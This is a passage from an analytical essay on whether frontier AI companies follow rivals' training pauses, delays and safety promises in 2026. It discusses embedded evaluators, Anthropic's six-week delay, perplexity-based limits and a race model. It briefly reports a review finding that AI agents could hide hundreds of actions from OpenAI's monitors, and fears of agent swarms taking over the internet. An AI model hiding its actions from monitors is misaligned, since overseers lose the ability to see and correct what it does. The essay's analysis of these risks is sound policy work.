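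Anthropic also had accidents, though less serious ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training.

These pauses refute the strongest version of the forecast, that frontier companies will keep training whatever happens. They are weak evidence about whether a company would stop because a rival had. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 while OpenAI's training was suspended (on 22 September, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*). But this does not show Anthropic ignored OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI seems not to have announced it until a few days later.

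One company's accident can still change what another does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He was responding to a rival's failure rather than to a rival's restraint. A developer may therefore influence its rivals by publishing frank accounts of its accidents, whether or not it also stops.

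### A promise that a rival matched

The best evidence that rivals respond comes from 12 September, when Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators". These are outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access who check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised that his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right", which commits him to no particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

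Altman might well have spoken in favour of a slowdown without Anthropic's example. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own, which supported voluntary slowdowns until the companies had shared safety standards.

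Pachocki had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter in which 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. So had Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. Since senior scientists at both companies had signed the letter, the companies were likely to start sounding alike. The evaluator promise is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI adopted Anthropic's particular measure the day Anthropic proposed it.

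Both companies have done some of what they promised. Amodei wrote at the end of November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are doing good things but are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found in a pilot review at OpenAI that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

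Letting in inspectors costs far less than stopping a training run, so a rival that matches the first may still refuse the second. Some invented figures show how much a careful developer should learn from a cheap promise. Suppose that it starts with a 15% estimate that its rival would answer a pause with a pause. A rival of that kind would match a promise about evaluators nine times in ten. A rival that would ignore a pause might match it seven times in ten, because the promise is cheap and looks good. Once the rival has matched it, the estimate becomes

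0.15 × 0.9 / (0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.7) = 18.5%,

which is still short of the 20% at which pausing first becomes the safer choice in the running example. Now suppose that the rival matches a costly delay, which a willing rival would do six times in ten and an unwilling one only once in ten. The same calculation raises the estimate from 15% to about 51%. Altman's promise should therefore have moved the forecast a little, and a matching delay would move it a long way.

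### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, is a better test because, according to Amodei, no safety incident prompted it. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how far it behaves as people intend. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied in January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to make future models more capable.

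*AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios report, lists the proposals the other companies made in response that day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. None of the listed responses included a delay, although it was too soon to expect one.

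Anthropic had disclosed the delay a month earlier. Tech Trenches found it among the risk factors in the prospectus the company filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon still came out in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) dates the Google model to 18 November and counts it as the fourth Gemini 4 model since mid-October. But a sentence in a prospectus is closer to the running example's silent stop than to a public stop that inspectors have verified. The November releases show only that an obscure announcement did not stop OpenAI or Google from releasing models.

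Rivals also have reason to doubt that the delay was real. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one, and a reader of StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the company merely had a gap between training runs. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could confirm or refute the delay if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

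People also disagree about how much difference the delay made. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly low. Both men could be right, since a product can come out six weeks late even if the research behind it has barely slowed. But Anthropic has not yet given its rivals proof that it would accept a real slowdown.

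The waiting period may matter more. In Lifland's model, Anthropic would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it kept to a 14-day wait for as long as AI was taking over that research. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of every frontier company would delay full automation by about two months. Both estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

Companies often say that investors would punish a delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the announcement may have had nothing to do with the rise. Even so, a rival that cites investor pressure as a reason not to delay has to explain why Anthropic's shares didn't fall.

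An earlier case is less encouraging. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, at least one rival kept advancing while Anthropic withheld the finished model, though Anthropic had not stopped its research.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic felt able to delay in November partly because Chinese companies were falling behind. He adds that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. If he is right, OpenAI's unintended delay made it easier for Anthropic to hold back, which would be some evidence that a company slows down when it expects others to. But this evidence is weak because he is guessing at Anthropic's motives.

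### A limit that both sides could check

Companies that are willing to stop together still have to agree on when. In November Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits on their models' capabilities, which none of them would pass until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gives the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* tokens that actually occur in a passage, its log-perplexity is

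−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

A lower figure means better prediction. Exame reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

OpenAI published these measurements even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Pachocki concedes this in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and he says that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs it. Publishing them is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to pace its work than a speech in favour of pacing would be, though OpenAI did not promise to stop at any particular figure by itself.

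The measure needs work before rivals could rely on it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' scores. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is −90 for each. If the first company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 180, their models score 0.69 and 0.50. A common limit of 0.6 would stop the second company and let the first continue, although neither model is better.

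Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would still have to test their models on the same text and find another measure for the later stages of training, which can make a model more capable without changing the pretraining figure. Without an agreed method, two companies could each keep to the limit by their own measurements and still think the other had broken it.

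### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have also studied races with mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an early example by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety, *s*, is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

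Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's ability, and that one is ahead by an amount Δ, measured in the same units as safety. The team behind has two options. If it lets the leader win, it can expect a value of *s*(1 − *e*). If it wants to overtake, it must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then about the value it can expect. It will hold back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

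With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can therefore be at most 40% safe before its rival would rather overtake it. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. The rival in this model is entirely selfish, but its conduct still depends on the size of the lead and on how much it minds losing. A careful developer could try to reduce how much its rival minds losing by promising to share the benefits of its AI or to give outsiders some control over it.

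Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is a reason to be wary of OpenAI publishing its measurements, since a company that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead. However, the teams in the model cannot inspect each other's safeguards or sign agreements. Sharing information about safeguards might make an agreement possible, even if sharing information about capabilities made the race closer, so a careful developer should not assume that the two have the same effect. The model also assumes a single winner and does not show how real executives behave.

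### Forecasts that help to come true

A public forecast of racing can make racing more likely by changing what other developers expect. Suppose a developer in the running example puts its rival's chance of pausing at 18%, just above the one-in-six threshold, and is about to pause. Then the head of the rival company declares that nobody in the industry will ever stop. The developer lowers its estimate to 15% and races instead. If its estimate had started at 60%, the same drop of three percentage points would not have changed its decision. Such forecasts do the most harm when developers are close to the threshold.

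There is good evidence for only half of this process. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause because of what it expected rivals to do, so expectations do affect commitments. It is much less clear that its announcement made anyone else less willing to stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added clauses about rivals to their safety policies in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the rewrite cannot explain those clauses. The clauses may even have reinforced Anthropic's pessimism about its rivals.

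The Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests another way a forecast can backfire. Amodei proposed coordination with China but also wanted to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, because he expected authoritarian states to press on if others slowed down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut it out of global governance. People who see a slowdown as a way to hold them back have less reason to join it. However, the newspaper's criticism is not evidence that any Chinese developer sped up.

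Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Under this plan, the United States would give up some of its lead to find out how China would respond.

Public statements can also raise expectations. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July letter because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows and knows that the others know. The letter openly describes the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, but presents it as a problem that the signatories want governments to help solve. Readers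 therefore learn both that companies are likely to race at present and that many of their staff would welcome a way to stop.

### Who could move whom, and how soon

OpenAI and Anthropic already influence each other on inspection and disclosure. One promise came within hours, and the first evaluators started work within three months. Neither company has yet shown that it would suspend training because the other had. The next few months will test this better. If evaluators confirm Anthropic's delay and it lasts into 2027, OpenAI and Google will have seen a leading rival pause. If they still carry on exactly as before, a careful developer should lower its estimate of how likely they are to follow a pause.

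Some companies seem more likely to respond to a government than to a competitor. In September, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although he cited Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat). Two weeks later, Meta signed the White House accord along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary.

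According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the accord's signers agreed on 3 December to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. Outsiders will soon be able to see which companies have met these deadlines. But none of the measures limits how fast anyone trains AI models, and in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

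A law could bind companies that won't follow another company's example. Ya Libnan reports that no new laws were passed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, but legislators have started work on some. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A revised bill in Congress would set minimum federal standards and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects to Amodei's similar plan, arguing that small companies cannot absorb the fixed costs of regulation as large ones can. His objection concerns which developers a law should cover and does not address whether the largest should have to slow down.

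Chinese developers are the hardest for an American company to influence, and it has limited time to try. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month lead would cover only four six-week delays if the Chinese companies did not slow down too. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Only governments can negotiate limits that bind both countries, and so far the White House has announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

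A careful developer that must decide on a release within the next few weeks can therefore treat the plans of Chinese companies, and probably those of Google and Meta, as fixed. It is less justified in doing so when planning its training for the rest of 2027, especially in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI's leaders have publicly asked for common limits and have not yet received a detailed offer.
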